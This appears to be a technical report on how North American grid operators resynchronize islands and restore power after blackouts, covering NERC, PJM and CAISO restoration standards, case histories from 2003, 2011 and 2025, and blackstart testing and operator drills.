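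If both voltages equal V and the angle between them is δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

2 × V × sin(δ ÷ 2)

If both islands have voltage V, the voltage across the open breaker is 17 percent of V when the voltages are 10 degrees out of phase, equal to V at 60 degrees, and twice V at 180. A larger voltage across the breaker produces a larger current when it closes. In the worst case, the weaker island's generators can deliver about twice the current of a short circuit at the breaker. A report on synchronizing by IEEE PSRC, a committee of engineers who specialize in protective relays, divides the consequences of a failed closure into electrical and mechanical transients. The current can force generator and transformer windings out of place, and the sudden torque can crack a turbine shaft.

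A frequency difference makes power swing back and forth over the new connection while the rotors settle to one speed. A voltage difference drives reactive power from the higher side to the lower.

Operators compare the two islands on a synchroscope, a dial whose needle shows the phase angle between them and turns at a speed equal to their difference in frequency. PJM wants the needle moving slowly in the "fast" direction, which means the incoming side has a slightly higher frequency. A synchronism-check relay blocks the breaker from closing unless the differences between the islands are within its settings, but operators still have to adjust the generators to meet those settings. PJM accepts the relay only if the person closing the breaker can see the phase angle, and it forbids any attempt to join islands without a synchroscope or a synchronism-check relay.

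Reliability coordinators publish few numerical limits on how closely islands must match before they are joined. PJM's synchronizing instructions call for matched frequencies and for voltages "as close as possible", but set no maximum angle. CAISO is the reliability coordinator for much of the West under the name RC West. Its *Reliability Coordinator Area Restoration Plan* (2024) requires the transmission operators involved to agree on the allowable differences in frequency, angle and voltage before they proceed. If CAISO has its own figures, they may be in an attachment called "Restoration Principles", which its *Operating Procedures Index List* (2026) marks as restricted.

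For comparison, common limits for connecting a single large generator to a running grid are differences of 10 degrees in phase angle, 0.067 hertz in frequency and 5 percent in voltage. At 0.067 hertz, the synchroscope needle takes 15 seconds to go around and is within 10 degrees of a match for only about 0.8 seconds. Islands may run within a much wider range of frequencies. If two islands were at opposite ends of PJM's range of 59.75 to 61 hertz, the needle would turn more than once a second.

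### What the coordinator's plan must contain

Under Requirement R1 of EOP-006-3, the coordinator's plan covers separations as well as blackouts and stays in effect until the area is fully reconnected, including to its neighbors. One damaged line to a neighboring region could therefore keep the plan in effect for days after local operators had completed their own plans. CAISO allows for this by letting coordinators consider returning part of the grid to normal operations before reconnection is complete.

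CAISO also exempts deliberate local islanding that already has an operating plan. In July 2026 it widened its restoration plan to cover disturbances that affect several transmission operators and may stem from instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures, according to its *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0310 and RC0460* (2026).

NERC requires six parts in the plan. Three cover reporting, sharing information and the coordinator's role as the main contact. The other three govern how the grid comes back together, and NERC leaves their content to each coordinator:

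| Part of R1 | PJM | CAISO (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: strategy and minimum criteria | Power for nuclear plants; connections among all its transmission owners and to all neighboring coordinators | The same aims, plus returning authority to the balancing authorities |
| 1.2: when to reconnect | Each area can control frequency and voltage; reserves cover the largest loss in the combined area | The combined island can survive any credible single failure; operators have agreed on tolerances, transfer limits and who regulates frequency |
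| 1.6: when to hand back operations | PJM has verified its data and can calculate the area's control error | Frequency and voltage no longer dictate the next load; the balancing authority has enough generation, data and communications; a joint plan covers the remaining load |

Neither coordinator's minimum criteria include reconnecting homes or businesses. While islands are being stabilized, CAISO prioritizes restoring load only when doing so helps control frequency or voltage.

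The control error in PJM's criterion measures how far an area's frequency and power exchanges are from their scheduled values. PJM can calculate it for up to ten separate islands. Until PJM takes over, the transmission owners balance their own areas. When areas join, the largest controls frequency, and the smaller ones hold the flow on their connecting lines to an agreed schedule. PJM then starts by dispatching plants manually, without its energy market.

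NERC's wording on returning operations to the balancing authority is inconsistent. In EOP-005-3, NERC replaced "authority" with "operations", explaining in its 2017 petition that a transmission operator never takes authority from the balancing authority. By that account, the coordinator takes operational authority, assigns tasks and gradually returns operations. But EOP-006-3 still requires criteria for transferring "operations and authority", and under CAISO's criteria the transmission operator transfers both. The people involved in a restoration would need to settle beforehand who directs the power plants.

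### The duties NERC removed

Version 2 of the two restoration standards had three requirements on coordinating and resynchronizing islands. NERC rated the risk from violating each one as high, but version 3 contains none of them.

| Retired requirement | What it required | NERC's reason for retiring it |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-005-2 R8 | A transmission operator could resynchronize with a neighbor only with the coordinator's authorization or under its established procedures | Part 1.1 of EOP-005-3 and another standard, IRO-001-1.1, already covered it |
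| EOP-006-2 R7 | The coordinator had to monitor and coordinate restoration, act to bring frequency within limits, and use its strategies if the plan failed | The duty to "implement" the plan and a pending definition of "Reliability Coordinator" covered it |
| EOP-006-2 R8 | The coordinator had to coordinate or authorize resynchronization across operators' or coordinators' boundaries, and use its strategies if that failed | The same |

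The wording of the first comes from NERC (2014), and the wording of the other two comes from NERC's 2016 draft of version 3, which shows the deleted text. NERC agreed with its expert panel that the two coordinator duties were "a logical action that does not require a standard."

Reliability coordinators will probably keep monitoring restorations even though NERC deleted the instruction to do so. The case for deleting the transmission operator's duty to get authorization is weaker. NERC acknowledged that Part 1.1 does not expressly mention resynchronization, but said the industry understands the step well. An operator may understand that the islands have to be joined and still be tempted, after ten hours of restoration, to skip the call to the coordinator.

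### Where the authority rests now

In the petition, NERC relied on a clause in IRO-001-1.1 that gave coordinators "clear decision-making authority" to direct others. Its Board had already adopted version 4 of that standard in November 2014, and the phrase is not in it. The newer text, NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), has three requirements:

- The coordinator must act to address reliability in its area, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions.
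- Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers must comply, unless they physically cannot or compliance would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.
- Anyone who cannot carry out an instruction must inform the coordinator.

The coordinator can therefore order two operators to connect or to wait. But the duty to obey orders does not require an operator to ask before connecting. An operator that connects to a neighbor without calling anyone has not breached that duty if the coordinator gave no instruction.

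Part 1.3 of EOP-005-3 is the better basis for requiring permission, though NERC did not cite it when explaining the retirement of R8. Part 1.3 requires the restoration plan to include procedures for reconnecting with other transmission operators "under the direction of" the reliability coordinator. If those procedures require the coordinator's approval, an operator that reconnects without it has failed to implement its plan.

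The coordinators' own documents specify when operators need approval. PJM requires approval before two transmission owners connect. CAISO's 2024 plan requires permission before operators first join islands across the boundary between their areas. Within one operator's area, it requires only notice, and only when the island's load exceeds 500 megawatts. CAISO revised the section on operators' duties in 2026, so these details may have changed. Its checklist for reviewing operators' plans also includes entries for the pages that describe the synchronizing points and the requirement to obtain approval. The old rule has in effect moved from a national standard into regional documents, where a coordinator can change it without an industry ballot or FERC's approval.

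CAISO's 2026 revision also gives the coordinator more control over timing. It adds a step for blackouts that span several operators' areas, in which the coordinator approves going ahead with restoration only after a coordinated assessment and stabilization. This should keep operators from interfering with each other's work, but substation batteries drain and steam plants cool while the assessment goes on.

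### What people still have to judge

Before islands join, PJM wants each area to be able to withstand the connection and help control the larger system. CAISO tests the combined island against single failures. Neither appears to require a small island to be able to survive the loss of its largest plant before it may join. That makes sense, because an island that couldn't survive that loss has the most to gain from a connection.

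The first tie line to be closed needs enough capacity for the expected flow, and its substation needs a synchronizing device and a reliable link to the operator in charge. PJM also tells operators to choose other lines in advance, to use if the first attempt fails or to strengthen the connection if it succeeds. The second line is easier to close because both sides then have the same frequency. If the angle between them is still too wide, operators shift generation from one side to the other to narrow it.

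Suppose one island could lose 90 megawatts at once and another 500. They need a total of 590 megawatts of reserve while separate but only 500 once joined, as long as the connecting line can carry reserve power from one to the other. Waiting for more reserve before joining the islands can therefore delay the connection that would reduce how much they need.

PJM settles one kind of conflict between neighboring areas in advance. Once an area is stable, a neighbor's request for power to start its plants takes priority over reconnecting more of the area's own customers. In other disputes within its area, a coordinator can issue an instruction. It cannot instruct another coordinator in this way, because IRO-001-4 does not list coordinators among those who must comply. IRO-014-3 requires a coordinator to notify other coordinators affected by an emergency in its area. EOP-006-3 has a 30-day process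 for resolving conflicts between written plans, but that does not help when coordinators disagree during restoration about whether to close a particular breaker.

### A small island beside a large one

The island from the previous section has a 100-megawatt hydro unit and a 300-megawatt steam unit. Suppose they are producing 40 and 90 megawatts, for 130 megawatts of load. A neighboring transmission operator has an island with 4,000 megawatts of capacity and 2,400 of load, and its largest unit is producing 500. The operator offers to connect the islands over a 138-kilovolt line that can carry 100 megawatts. A crew is already at the substation. A much larger 230-kilovolt line is also available, but its crew is 40 minutes away.

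The small island's operator would prefer to wait those 40 minutes, because an 80-megawatt gas turbine will be ready by then. The island now has only 30 megawatts of emergency reserve, half of it relay load, to cover the loss of the steam unit. By PJM's rule of thumb, the gas turbine could pick up 20 megawatts, and an equal amount of added relay load would bring the reserve to 70. The island would still not be secure, because it would lose 90 megawatts if the steam unit failed.

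A connection does much more. These are the approximate effects, using PJM's 3-hertz formula:

| Event | Small island alone | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Its steam unit trips | Probable blackout | Frequency falls by 0.07 Hz |
| The large island loses 500 MW | No effect | Frequency falls by 0.38 Hz |

Failures in the large island would now affect the small one, but a drop to 59.62 hertz is much better than a blackout. The coordinator should probably approve the connection now, provided the large island has a steady frequency and the 500 megawatts of reserve. If its frequency is still swinging after the last block of load, everyone should wait, because the small island's operator would be trying to match a changing frequency.

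The closure needs care. The power surge when the breaker closes is roughly

V² ÷ X × sin δ

where X is the total reactance, or opposition to alternating current, between the two islands' generators. With an X of 40 ohms at 138 kilovolts, an error of 10 degrees would cause a surge of about 83 megawatts, nearly as much as the steam unit produces. An error of 2 degrees would cause about 17. A tolerance that suits a large generator on a strong grid may therefore be too loose here. If the small island runs 0.02 hertz faster than the large one, the needle moves 7 degrees a second and stays within 2 degrees of a match for a little over half a second.

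After closing the line, the operator may want to import power and reconnect customers, but should import no more than about 10 megawatts until the 230-kilovolt line is also closed. The first line is rated for 100 megawatts, and if the steam unit tripped, nearly all of its 90 megawatts would have to come over that line. This limit is lower than the 60 megawatts of imports that the island's two units and its relays could cover if the line tripped. PJM lets the two sides agree on a schedule of zero, which would be a sensible start.

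The small island's operator also gives up some of its freedom to restore or shed load as it sees fit. Under PJM's rules for areas PJM is balancing, connected areas share, in proportion to their load, any further cuts needed to control frequency, so the small island would have to shed about 15 megawatts of a 300-megawatt cut.

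## How operators restored past North American blackouts

Most of the detailed public record of how North American operators rebuild a grid comes from the blackout of August 14, 2003. By 4:11 p.m., failures that began in Ohio had spread across the Northeast and cut off about 61,800 megawatts of load, affecting some 50 million people. Operators in New York, Ontario, Michigan and Ohio then restored power at the same time, each from a different starting point. NERC's standards were not yet mandatory in the United States, but New York and Ontario already had restoration plans and held regular exercises.

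### New York: steadying the island that survived

New York's grid operator, NYISO, reported in its *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005) that the state's load fell from about 28,700 megawatts to 5,716 in ten minutes. The remaining load was in an island covering much of upstate New York. Hydro plants at Niagara Falls and on the St. Lawrence River, on both sides of the border, kept the island running with help from Quebec. NYISO's plan called for rebuilding a backbone first, and about 60 percent of it was still in service.

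The plan relied on blackstart units at three sites. The units at Niagara and St. Lawrence never stopped running. At 4:27 p.m. NYISO ordered the third site, the Blenheim-Gilboa pumped-storage plant, to start. Its units started as planned but could not connect because the voltages at the two ends of the outgoing line differed too much. The synchroscope there also behaved erratically until an operator switched to a spare. Voltage settled only after another major line returned to service at 7:05, and three lines at Gilboa were back in service within the next 15 minutes.

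Meanwhile, NYISO's first priority was to join the island to PJM's grid at Ramapo, northwest of New York City, so that the rest of the Eastern Interconnection would hold the island's frequency steady. The operators were short of generation, so they could connect only limited load to hold voltage down. At 6:01 they ordered an upstate utility to cut 300 megawatts. A minute later they tried to close the connection at Ramapo and failed, because the frequencies were too different.

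The two grids joined at 6:52 at South Ripley, near Lake Erie, rather than at Ramapo. An automatic scheme at South Ripley had been ready since the blackout to reclose a line to Pennsylvania. Once the operators' adjustments had matched the two sides closely enough, the relay allowed the breaker to close. The people working on Ramapo did not know this and kept preparing to connect the island. When NYISO ordered the closure at 7:06, the technician at Ramapo saw the synchroscope needle at twelve o'clock, most likely because the grids were already connected.

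From there, operators extended two routes south toward New York City. Con Edison, the city's utility, also brought in power from New Jersey to a plant at Linden, which then made a black start at 11:30 p.m. Long Island had separated completely. Its operators built four electrical islands of several hundred megawatts each, joined them, and connected to the rest of the state only at 5:12 a.m. NYISO credits plant staff who could manually hold their units at exactly the output the control room requested.

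### Ontario: working outward from several islands

Ontario lost about 23,000 of its 24,050 megawatts. *August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a review led by the province's grid operator, the Independent Electricity Market Operator (now IESO), lists five surviving islands. One was the northwest, which was still connected to Manitoba and Minnesota. In two others, hydro plants at Niagara and Cornwall, at opposite ends of Lake Ontario, served small parts of the province and much larger loads in New York. The last two islands had 20 and 30 megawatts of load.

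The plan called for restoring grid power to nuclear plants first, then power to substations and generating stations, then telecommunications. Customers came next, but only as needed to control voltage and stabilize the generators. Operators worked outward from several islands at once. The times below come from NYISO's report, the Ontario review and the Independent Electricity Market Operator's *August 14 Blackout Significant Restoration Milestones* (2003).

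| Time | New York | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| 4:42 p.m. | | First line energized from Niagara toward the Bruce nuclear plant |
| 5:15 | NYISO tells utilities to follow their local plans | First line energized from Cornwall; Chats Falls hydro plant restarts with power from Quebec |
| 6:52–7:08 | Two connections to PJM | |
| 7:13–9:13 | | Three Bruce reactors return |
| 10:37 | | Restored lines complete a loop around Lake Ontario |
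| 12:08 a.m. | The two routes from upstate meet north of New York City | |
| 1:53 | New England reconnects | |
| 5:12–5:20 | Long Island reconnects | Minimum backbone complete |
| 6:26 p.m. | | All transmission back except the ties to Michigan |
| 10:30–10:40 | All customers back | Last limits on local utilities' load end |

The Bruce reactors were back on the grid within five hours because they had kept running at reduced power while disconnected. PJM's training material lists a restart time of at least 24 hours for nuclear units, so a planner using that figure would have left the reactors out of the first day of restoration.

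The island that Ontario shared with New York held up Ontario's operators early on. According to the Ontario review, the island's frequency was far below standard and in danger of collapse, which essentially halted progress for some time. NYISO describes the same island as "relatively stable" at 5 p.m., though it also mentions large swings in frequency and voltage.

The delay used up battery power at substations. A standby generator failed at a central control center 89 minutes into the blackout, and operators could not monitor or control more than half of the province's transmission stations until crews could reach them. Operating a station by hand also sometimes disabled the equipment that checks whether two islands match.

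Breakers caused another delay. More than 2,000 had to be opened, and the plan told companies to do this themselves as soon as their lines went dead. Some did not, so the grid operator had to telephone them or wait for someone to reach the site. One of the operators quoted in Plant's *An insider’s perspective on the worst blackout in North America* recalled staff working a bank of six phones for about 20 hours, in four-hour shifts.

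The shortage continued after the grid was rebuilt because many generators needed days of work before they could run reliably. Ontario stayed at EEA 3 on Friday and at EEA 2 until August 22, and the provincial government asked everyone to halve their electricity use.

### Michigan and Ohio

The August 14, 2003 blackout left 2.3 million Michigan customers without power, and the state's three main utilities began restoration from very different positions. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Report on August 14th Blackout* (2003) covers each utility in detail.

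Detroit Edison lost nearly its whole system and sent staff out under blackstart procedures that dated from the 1965 Northeast blackout. But two units at the St. Clair plant were still running, in an island of about 89 megawatts, and several lines to neighboring utilities were live. Operators used two of those lines to carry power to the Harbor Beach and St. Clair plants, and reached St. Clair's main 120-kilovolt bus at 8:15 p.m. In the south, they used a line from Ohio to reach the Monroe plant between 10:00 and 10:30.

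Most customers waited much longer. By Friday afternoon Detroit Edison had restored 16 percent of its load, according to ENR's *Utilities Fight to Return Power to the People After Largest Blackout Ever*. At four of its generating plants, safety disks had burst to release steam pressure, and staff had to replace them before restarting. None of those four plants was back at full load on Friday, but six of the 13 plants without burst disks were. The computer system that dispatched repair crews had also lost power, so the utility faxed work orders to its regional centers, and some crews had to drive back to collect them.

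Consumers Energy, which serves much of the rest of the Lower Peninsula, lost only part of its system and could restore that part from its own live grid. It had reconnected all of its roughly 118,400 affected customers by 10:05 p.m. Twenty-five minutes later, one of the three lines feeding the restored area tripped. The other two overloaded and opened, and up to 70,100 customers lost power. All three lines had been within their limits, but two could not carry the area's load on their own. They might have carried a smaller load. The second restoration took three hours, about half as long as the first.

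Lansing's municipal utility used power from Consumers Energy to restart its plants. It had a path to deliver that power to the plants by 6:30 p.m., but it reconnected its first customers only at 10:19 p.m. and its last at 4:21 a.m.

Much less is on record about Ohio, and there appears to be no public account of the order in which its operators energized their lines. Secure the Grid (2019), a group that campaigns for grid security, reproduces a table of utilities' reports that lists 7,000 megawatts and 1.2 million customers lost in northeast Ohio. Fox News' *Cities Climb Back From Blackout of 2003* reported that most of those affected had power by Friday afternoon, although Cleveland's taps still produced only a trickle.

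### Two cities with live grids next door

On September 8, 2011, San Diego, northern Baja California, and parts of Arizona and inland Southern California lost about 7,900 megawatts. The blackout affected 2.7 million customers (FERC/NERC, 2012). The area had separated from the rest of the western grid and then broken into three islands, all of which collapsed within 20 seconds.

No utility needed its blackstart plan, because each could reach a part of its own or a neighbor's grid that was still live. San Diego's utility restored its 500-kilovolt transmission within two hours, its 230-kilovolt lines within 12 hours, and power to all its customers after 12 hours. Restoring all 2,229 megawatts of its lost generation took 39 hours. Utilities in Arizona and the Imperial Valley restored power to all their customers in six to six and a half hours, and Baja California took ten hours.

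The main delays arose over who could decide. Southern California Edison wanted to send power to San Diego through the switchyard of the San Onofre nuclear plant, where a protective scheme had locked the breakers open. Edison and the plant's operators debated for 30 minutes what conditions they had to meet before resetting the scheme. Later, a plant operator opened a breaker on the line carrying power to San Diego without the others' agreement, which left that line less secure. FERC and NERC concluded that WECC, then the reliability coordinator, could have taken a more active role as a neutral decision-maker.

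Restoration can be slow even when neighboring grids are still running. In July 1977, New York City lost about 6,000 megawatts in a blackout confined to Con Edison's area, and the outage lasted about 25 hours. In 2003, when the whole region was dark, Con Edison's customers waited up to 29 hours for power. The city's long underground cables, which are hard to energize without load, may be part of the reason restoration was slow.

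### How often operators needed blackstart units

| System | Lost | Where the first power came from | Part played by its own blackstart units | All customers back after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York without Long Island, 2003 | Most of the state's 22,984 MW | Surviving upstate island, then PJM | Gilboa and Linden started, but other sources led | About 30 hours |
| Long Island, 2003 | The rest of that total | Its own generators | Essential for 13 hours | About 30 hours |
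| Ontario, 2003 | About 23,000 MW | Surviving hydro islands and Quebec | Small | About 30 hours |
| Detroit Edison, 2003 | 2.1 million customers | Live lines to neighbors | Secondary | Up to two days |
| Consumers Energy, 2003 | About 1,000 MW | Its own live grid | None | 6 hours, before the second outage |
| Lansing, 2003 | Whole city system | Consumers Energy | None | 12 hours |
| Southern California, Arizona and Baja California, 2011 | About 7,900 MW | Live grids nearby | None | 6 to 12 hours |

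Only Long Island had to depend on its own units through the night. The plans started from a total blackout, which is the safest assumption, but operators spent most of their time working out what had survived and how to use it. This would probably not hold everywhere. Texas would depend far more on blackstart units if its whole grid collapsed, because it has so little connection to its neighbors.

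In the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, Spain could draw on live neighbors and Portugal could not. According to the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, Spain had a live line from France within 11 minutes and one from Morocco within about half an hour, while several of its hydro plants began black starts. Portugal borders only Spain, which was also blacked out. Portugal's two blackstart plants succeeded only after failed attempts, one nearly four hours into the blackout and the other nearly five, so the country had no restored supply for most of the afternoon. It got its first line from Spain about an hour after the second plant started. Even so, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored after 12 hours, while Spain's took roughly 15 and a half.

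### Decisions the plans had left open

NYISO and Ontario's operator both concluded that their restoration plans had worked. They were reviewing their own performance, but the record mostly supports their conclusion about the plans' priorities. Neither plan could specify the restoration paths in advance. The Ontario review praises its plan for being strategic enough to fit any circumstances, but also recommends adding more technical detail about those paths.

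Ontario's operators had planned to build a restoration path from Chats Falls toward Cornwall to support the plant there. When equipment trouble held up the route out of Cornwall, they redirected the Chats Falls effort toward the Toronto area and moved the Cornwall route from 230-kilovolt to 500-kilovolt lines. In Detroit, an oil refinery released hydrocarbons, and the evacuation around it blocked several of Detroit Edison's plans for reaching power plants in the south of the city. The utility eventually got through with help from the police.

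**Trusting or doubting the readings.** Consumers Energy started extra generation because it had lost several plants and believed it was short of power. But its frequency was above 60 hertz, a sign of surplus. The operators held output steady until they understood why, and from 5 to 7 p.m. they reduced output at a pumped-storage plant. Ontario's operators at first counted the Niagara and Cornwall islands as separate, then later confirmed that they were connected through New York. In both cases the operators had misjudged the state of the grid, and their instruments were not wrong.

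**Holding back load.** On Friday morning New York's demand rose faster than its power plants came back online. NYISO warned of rolling blackouts at 9:25 and ordered a cut of 300 megawatts at 9:33, which it had fully reversed by 10:24. On a conference call an hour and a half before the order, the utilities had agreed to divide any cut according to each company's share of the load connected at that moment, because the usual shares made little sense with a third of the state still without power. In Michigan, Consumers Energy lowered the limit on a line that had tripped overnight to the highest flow it had sustained in the past, and cut off up to 17,500 customers the next morning to stay within it.

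Ontario and Michigan could have reconnected earlier. Because nobody yet knew what had caused the blackout, the two sides agreed to wait for engineering studies and closed the ties on the evening of August 17, three days after the collapse. This caution limited Ontario's imports while the province was rationing power.

Consumers Energy brought in staff from western and central Michigan to reset relays that it believed had tripped, but the relays had not tripped and the crews went home. In northern Ontario, a maintenance crew acted without waiting for instructions. It isolated a generating station and restarted a unit before the pressure that works its controls ran out, which helped the local utility restore its own lines. An operator at San Onofre also acted independently in 2011, but made a line less secure. The difference was that others were relying on that line, while the Ontario crew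 was working on an isolated station.

NYISO's staff also had to improvise some of their roles, which no procedure had defined. One group tracked restored lines and prepared the next steps with the utilities, and another kept in touch with neighboring regions. Earlier drills had covered only the system operators.

### What a model could learn from these records

A program could be trained on only a handful of real restorations, and several entries in the table above are from the same afternoon. Those entries are not independent, because New York and Ontario shared an electrical island and Detroit's progress depended on its neighbors'.

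Risk is hard to estimate from so few cases. Suppose an analyst found ten independent restorations in which no island collapsed a second time. At 95 percent confidence, the true chance of a second collapse could still be as high as 26 percent, because a process that fails 26 percent of the time gets through ten attempts without a failure about once in 20. That range is far too wide for choosing between two restoration methods.

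The data are also inconsistent. NYISO's report lists about 60 percent of the state's load as restored at 4 a.m. but 56 percent at 6 a.m., and doesn't explain the drop. Secure the Grid's table appears to give 1:03 p.m. on Saturday as the restoration time for Consumers Energy's area, whereas the Michigan Public Service Commission reported that the last customers had power back by 1:35 a.m. on Friday. The later time is close to when the last ties to Detroit Edison closed, so the two times probably mark different events. Treating them as the same event in a program's training data would introduce an error of about a day and a half.

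Even perfect logs would contain only the choices operators made, so readers could not tell from them whether Ontario would have finished restoration sooner by waiting for the original route out of Cornwall, or whether Consumers Energy's restored area would have stayed energized with half the load. The most detailed records are 15 and 23 years old and come from grids with far fewer batteries and solar plants than today's.

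The records are more useful for testing a simulator than for training a model directly. Engineers can check whether a simulated restoration takes a realistic number of hours, and they can add the kinds of failures that delayed real ones, such as a standby generator that stops after 89 minutes, a faulty synchroscope, breakers that nobody opened, or an evacuated neighborhood between the crew and the substation. A simulator in which every breaker responds and every phone call gets through would make any restoration tool look faster than it is. Control center recordings would help more than published reports because they show what operators knew when they made their decisions. Investigators used such recordings to find the 30-minute dispute at San Onofre.

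## Verifying restoration plans and drilling the people who use them

Blackouts are too rare to show whether a particular restoration plan works. NERC therefore requires utilities to check their plans, test their blackstart units and train their staff during normal operations. EOP-005-3 assigns most of this work to transmission operators, and EOP-006-3 makes reliability coordinators responsible for the drills.

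| Requirement | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-005-3 R6 | Verify at least every five years that the plan works, by analyzing real events, simulating or testing | Which blackout to assume, and how much detail to model |
| EOP-005-3 R7 | Require a test of each Blackstart Resource at least once every three calendar years | How long the test lasts, and whether it copies the plan's switching |
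| EOP-005-3 R8 | Train System Operators in restoration every year | Hours and method |
| EOP-005-3 R9 | Give field switching staff with "unique tasks" two hours of training every two calendar years | Which tasks are unique |
| EOP-005-3 R10 | Take part in the coordinator's drills when asked | Who attends |
| EOP-006-3 R7 | Train the coordinator's own System Operators every year | Hours and method |
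| EOP-006-3 R8 | Hold two drills, exercises or simulations a year, and ask each transmission operator to join one at least every two calendar years | Scenario, difficulty, realism and any pass mark |

### Verifying the plan

The R6 analysis must show that the blackstart units can supply the cranking paths and the first loads. It must also show that the plan has enough load in the right places and enough capable generators to keep voltage and frequency within limits. An operator that relies on simulation needs both steady-state and dynamic simulations. A steady-state simulation checks voltages and power flows after each step of the plan has settled. A dynamic simulation tracks the system in the seconds before it settles, such as when the next plant starts its largest motor.

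Utilities can verify their restoration plans in very different ways and still comply. For a 2018 study of blackstart units, FERC staff worked with NERC, the regional bodies and nine volunteer organizations. Some of the nine simulated short circuits on the cranking path, while others assumed that a short circuit would trip the blackstart unit and they would have to start again. Some measured the motors at the next plant, and others estimated them with a formula.

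An error in the motor data can matter a lot when the blackstart unit is small. A large motor may draw about six times its normal power as it starts. If the model lists a motor at 3 megavolt-amperes (MVA) but its actual rating is 4 MVA, the starting demand is 24 MVA instead of 18. A 20-MVA blackstart unit could probably start a 3-MVA motor but might fail to start a 4-MVA one. FERC recommended that utilities check such data with the plant's owner.

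Five years is also a long time between verifications. FERC (2016) published the first of these joint reviews, which found the restoration plans of nine organizations mostly thorough and highly detailed. It recommended verifying a plan again after any change that could stop it from working, such as a new location for a blackstart unit. The nine organizations already did this, although no standard required it. The review also recommended that utilities update their plans for any long-lasting change to the grid, not only for permanent or planned ones.

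NERC's Board adopted EOP-005-3 a year later without either change. If a failed transformer blocks a cranking path for 14 months, the operator must consider it in the plan's annual review, but R4 requires a revised plan only for permanent modifications. The evidence clause for R6 calls for proof that the "latest" plan works, which suggests verifying each new version, but the requirement itself sets only the five-year limit. The standard reflects a third recommendation, to practice returning control to the balancing authority, by including that transition as a training topic in R8, though no requirement includes it in drills.

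### Testing the blackstart units

In an R7 test, the unit must start without help from the grid and energize a dead bus. If energizing a bus is not possible during the test, the tester may instead confirm that the unit is capable of it, for example by checking the relay that closes the breaker.

The interval between tests has a large effect on whether a unit will work when needed. Suppose a unit develops a hidden fault once every 15 years on average, and a test always finds it. With a test every three years, the fault goes unnoticed for an average of 18 months, so the unit would fail if needed on about 10 percent of days. Annual tests would reduce that to about 3 percent.

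A unit can also pass its test and fail in a blackout, as happened with one of the South Australian units that failed in 2016. Staff had always tested it with the breakers to the next plant already closed, so the plant's transformers came up to voltage gradually along with the generator. In the blackout, they connected the transformers after the generator had reached full voltage. The transformers drew a surge of current, and a breaker tripped. R7 would not necessarily prevent this, because it does not require a test to follow the switching sequence in the plan.

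Some utilities go further and energize the cranking path itself, which FERC calls expanded testing. One of the nine organizations found on its first attempt that its unit could not energize a 230/69-kilovolt transformer on the path. A transformer's iron core can keep 50 to 90 percent of its peak magnetic flux after it is switched off. If the breaker closes at the worst moment, the new peak, as a multiple of the normal one, is about

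r + 2 × v

where r is the share of flux left in the core and v is the applied voltage as a fraction of normal. With an r of 0.7, full voltage gives 2.7. The core saturates, and the transformer can draw several times its rated current. In later tests the staff lowered the generator's voltage from 13.8 kilovolts to about 4, which reduces the figure to about 1.3. They energized the whole path at that level, waited a few minutes and then raised the voltage to normal.

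Their test still stops one breaker short of the next plant, partly because the plant's owner fears damage. The test also has to fit into a two-hour window each year. Other organizations said they would have to cut off customers to free a cranking path for testing.

FERC's staff decided against recommending that NERC make expanded tests mandatory because they worried that owners would withdraw their units from blackstart service. Several of the nine had already lost units to retirement, though all still had enough of them. The staff recommended voluntary expanded tests where feasible, alternative fuel or firmer supply for units that depend on one fuel, and a closer look at what blackstart owners earn.

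The case against a mandatory test is weaker where the blackstart unit and the next plant are close together and no customers would lose power. ERCOT already requires more than NERC does, according to FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023):

| ERCOT test | What the unit must do | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Start without support from ERCOT's grid | 1 year |
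| Line energizing | Energize enough transmission to reach the loads it is meant to supply | 3 years |
| Load carrying | Stay stable while supplying load | 3 years |
| Next start | Start the next plant's largest required motor while controlling voltage and frequency | 5 years |

### Drills without a pass mark

A coordinator that holds only one drill in a year commits a moderate violation of EOP-006-3. Holding none is a severe violation, as is failing to ask an operator to take part. The violation levels don't depend on how well anyone performed.

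A coordinator's restoration drill can be a tabletop discussion of a blackout in which every line and unit in the plan works, or a simulation in which the first blackstart unit fails, the phones go dead and demand comes back at twice its normal level. Even if the operators in the simulation black out their island three times, NERC's standards do not require anyone to repeat the exercise.

R10 also requires organizations, not individual operators, to take part in drills. A utility with 24 System Operators can comply by sending four of them to one drill every two years, but each operator then gets a turn only once every 12 years. The annual training under R8 covers every operator, but it can be a classroom course.

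ERCOT runs a more demanding program. Each year it invites the generation and transmission companies in its restoration plan to a joint simulation, usually in person. According to FERC's 2023 study, which drew on nine electricity and gas companies in Texas, the simulator uses the grid's actual layout instead of a generic one. Participants said this helped them learn the plan. During the pandemic some people joined remotely, and a few companies found that more realistic because in a blackout they would be talking by phone. Others preferred to meet the people they would have to work with.

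The simulator includes cold load pickup, but transmission companies said the simulated surge lasts about 30 minutes and may not match real demand, especially after a blackout in extreme cold. An operator who has practiced only with that figure could add the next block of load too soon. Gas companies did not yet take part, though ERCOT planned to include them. FERC also wanted ERCOT to invite the owners of the plants that blackstart units would start next.

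NERC's standards require companies to attend this training when the coordinator asks them to, and the coordinator must ask at least once every two years. FERC writes that the standards require attendance every year, but attendance is annual because ERCOT chooses to ask every year.

Several utilities add drills of their own. One organization in the 2018 study bases its scenario on the equipment that is out of service that day. Some Texas companies interrupt their exercises with unexpected problems, such as a lost communications link or a sudden freeze. One blackstart owner runs two or three extra tests a year and includes new employees.

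### Restoring the grid without control-room computers

Control rooms rely on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from substations and lets operators control breakers remotely. A cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 showed that operators might have to work without it. FERC (2017) published a joint study of how eight organizations would restore power if SCADA or their energy management systems failed during a blackout.

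All eight said they could still carry out their plans, but more slowly. Crews would operate breakers by hand and report by phone or radio. Power plants would control frequency using their own instruments. In the control room, staff would mark up paper diagrams of the grid, and most would use a spreadsheet to track each island's load and reserves.

Relaying so many readings by voice creates room for error. Substation meters usually show amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts, so staff have to convert:

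MVA = √3 × kilovolts × amperes ÷ 1,000

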